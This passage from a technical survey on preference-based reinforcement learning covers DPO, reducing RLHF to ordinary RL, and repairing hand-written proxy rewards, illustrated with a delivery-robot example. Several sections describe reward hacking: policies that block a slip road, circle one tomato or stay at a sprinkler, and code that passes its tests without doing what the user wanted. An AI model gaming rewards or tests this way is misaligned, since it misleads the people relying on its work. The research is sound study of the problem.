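Pr(τ1 preferred) = σ(μ log(π(τ1 | q) / π₀(τ1 | q)) − μ log(π(τ2 | q) / π₀(τ2 | q)))

The developer adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit the recorded answers, without fitting a reward model or sampling new replies during training. In the table, people would prefer the better reply to the ordinary one with probability 0.881. For μ = 1, DPO fits this by multiplying the reference model's odds of writing the better reply instead of the ordinary one by e² ≈ 7.4.

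The derivation requires deterministic dynamics. For the delivery robot on a dry day, B is four times as likely as C whenever the robot enters the park. B is worth 3 more than C, so with μ = 1 the formula would require B to be 4 × e³ ≈ 80 times as likely as C. No policy can achieve this, because the robot can't choose whether the ground is soft. A language model writing alone can choose every token, so it can in principle produce any distribution over replies.

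Like maximum likelihood without a penalty, DPO diverges when all the answers about a pair favour the same reply. It pushes the probability of the other reply towards zero, however large μ is. Like *Contrastive Preference Learning*, it also produces no utility vector that could be used for planning if the task changes.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

With an explicit reward, the learner can use any method developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that for a wide class of problems this adds little or nothing to the number of episodes needed. They place an interface between the person and an ordinary learning algorithm, which asks it for the reward of each trajectory. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far and compares every trajectory with a fixed one, τ₀:

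1. If all the rewards in the set nearly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀, the interface returns that difference without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of votes into a utility difference, returns that and removes the rewards that don't fit.

For the delivery robot, let τ₀ be A. The interface has to ask about B and C, and with enough answers it learns that they are worth 2 and −1. If the algorithm then asks about the trajectory road, mud, mud, the interface can compute the answer from those two values, because the trajectory's difference vector is twice that of C minus that of B, which gives 2 × (−1) − 2 = −4. With 100 answers about each of B and C, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.55, so the interface might still have to ask about the trajectory if it needs more precision.

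The ordinary algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards, which Wang and colleagues show is usually easy to arrange. Ignoring logarithms, with S states, A actions and comparisons of single state-action pairs, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, the same as with numerical rewards. It also takes on the order of κ²H²S²A²/ε² answers to comparison queries.

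The number of answers doesn't depend on how many episodes the algorithm runs, but in this bound it exceeds the number of episodes unless H is larger than κ²SA. The extra burden of learning from preferences therefore falls mainly on the person answering the questions. When the dynamics are known, the learner doesn't need episodes to learn them, but it still needs the answers. For whole trajectories, κ² can reach hundreds of millions, and the method also relies on independent answers to repeated questions.

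The reduction needs a known link function and a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that comparisons may otherwise not determine the best policy. When no utility function can explain the preferences, they replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. For the cycle of muddy, cleaner and spotless routes, this policy takes each route a third of the time.

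Finding the von Neumann winner amounts to solving a game between two copies of the learner. When only the final state matters, each copy can run a standard algorithm on its own. If people do follow a utility function, the von Neumann winner has the highest expected utility when transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, but it may not when they are random.

### Repairing a reward that someone has written

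Often a designer can write a reward that is roughly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a proxy reward and learn a correction g from comparisons. In each round, their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the corrected reward and asks for comparisons between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. It then fits g by minimising three terms:

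- the usual cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward;
- where the original proxy agreed with the person, a penalty on g² for both trajectories;
- where it disagreed, a penalty on g² for the preferred trajectory only.

The last term makes the method lower the reward of the rejected trajectory instead of raising that of the preferred one. This suits proxy rewards that are too high, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking involve such proxies. The two penalties weaken as the method collects more answers.

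Suppose the designer of the delivery robot forgot about mud and wrote the utilities (0, 1, 0). After rain, this proxy values the park policy at 1.2 when it is really worth −0.4, so the robot enters the park. The reference policy stays on the road. If the person prefers B to A, the proxy was right, and the penalty keeps the corrections for road and park near zero. If they prefer A to C, the proxy was wrong, and only the utility of mud is free to change. Any correction for mud between −9 and −1.5 makes the robot choose the right route in both kinds of weather, so a rough estimate is enough.

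For known dynamics and linear utilities, the paper proves a regret bound for a version of its algorithm with an extra exploration step. This version compares the repaired policy with the reference only if both could still be the best and the distance between them is more than 1/C₁ of the largest distance between any two such policies. Otherwise it runs the two that are farthest apart, as LPbRL does. Its regret bound is C₁ times that of LPbRL, up to constants. With C₁ = 1 it always runs LPbRL's pair, and larger values only weaken the bound. So the theorem shows that using a proxy needn't do much harm, but it doesn't show that using one helps.

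Tests of this version used three random decision processes with six states, three actions and four steps, small enough to list all 729 policies that depend only on the state. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T. But the confidence width had to be set far below the theorem's value, because otherwise the algorithm would never have ruled out any policy.

The main experiments left out the extra exploration step, so the regret bound doesn't apply to them. They used four tasks in which optimising the proxy goes badly wrong:

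| Task | What the proxy rewards or omits | What the policy does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Rewards low treatment costs | Neglects the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards high average speed | Blocks the slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
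| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. With nine runs per method, PBRR did significantly better than every competing method in at least one round on all tasks except traffic, and no competitor did significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun. The competitors included a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that learned the reward from scratch, and others that repaired the proxy in different ways.

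After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato task, the method without a proxy had learned that trajectories with more visits to tomatoes were better. It rewarded every visit, although only the first visit to each tomato counts, so its policy circled a single tomato. A reward learned from comparisons can therefore be hacked, as a hand-written one can. Another method repaired the proxy using only comparisons between trajectories of its own policy. Those trajectories all headed for the sprinkler, so the method learned to value the tomatoes on the way there and never found the others.

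PBRR avoided this by including the reference policy, which doesn't have to be good, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well. A method that penalises the learner for departing from the reference policy does need a good one, because the penalty keeps the learner close to whatever the reference policy does.

PBRR needs a proxy reward that contains some information. With a random neural network as the proxy in the tomato task, it failed to reach near-optimal performance. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every flaw. A separate theorem, which assumes noiseless answers based on regret, guarantees only that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

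The experiments also use far more comparisons than one person would answer. Each round compares every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other, so the 6,241 comparisons involve only 158 trajectories. Sorting those trajectories might take a person much less effort, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Current practice

Most research on choosing questions assumes that the learner can wait for each answer before asking the next question. According to Agnihotri and colleagues, developers of language models usually collect preferences in fixed batches, train a reward model on them and then use that model to guide further training. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that exploration is still a problem with this approach, but it moves to the stage when someone decides which replies to compare.

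For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned reward because a program can provide a verifiable one, by checking the answer to a mathematical problem or running tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using rule-based rewards of this kind for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models trained on preferences for general requests. DeepSeek added the preference-based reward only late in training, because more training on it could lead to reward hacking. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar division, with a reward model trained on human preference data for requests that have no reference answer.

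Verifiable rewards can also be hacked, since a program may pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. They are proxy rewards in the sense of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, though usually more accurate ones on the tasks they cover.

### Which results carry over

| Part | Linear utilities, known dynamics | Christiano and colleagues | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Usually logistic in w·x | Logistic, with 10% random answers | Logistic for pairs, Plackett–Luce for rankings |
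| Features | Someone chooses φ(τ) | The reward networks learn them | The language model learns them from text |
| Reward model | w·φ(τ) | Average of several neural networks | Linear layer on a neural network, or implicit in the policy |
| Dynamics | Given | Unknown to the learner | Exact for one reply, unknown for a conversation |
| Choice of questions | Information gain, D-optimal design or random draws of w | Disagreement between networks | Mostly fixed batches |
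| Finding the policy | Value iteration | Trial and error in a simulator | PPO with a penalty, or DPO |

The results about what comparisons reveal apply almost unchanged to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The learned reward may include a different constant for each prompt, just as it may for each start state. These constants don't affect which reply to a given prompt is best, but they mean that a reply scoring 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a reply scoring 2 on another.

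The estimation results apply only to the last layer, and only while the features stay fixed. A developer could compute the design matrix for that layer and use it to choose a varied batch of comparisons. With 4,000 features, however, testing every direction of w would take at least 4,000 comparisons, and the confidence ellipsoid would not account for errors in the features themselves.

The planning results apply least to RLHF as practised. LPbRL has to search over pairs of policies, which is already impractical for small problems. The randomised algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues needs only a planner, for which they suggest PPO. But its guarantee requires a nearly optimal policy for each random draw of the utilities, and PPO provides no way to check that its policy qualifies. For a language model, each draw would also require another round of fine-tuning.

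Regret during learning matters less here too. Raters see the bad replies before the model is released, when those replies do little harm beyond taking up the raters' time. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a learning method by the final policy it produces.
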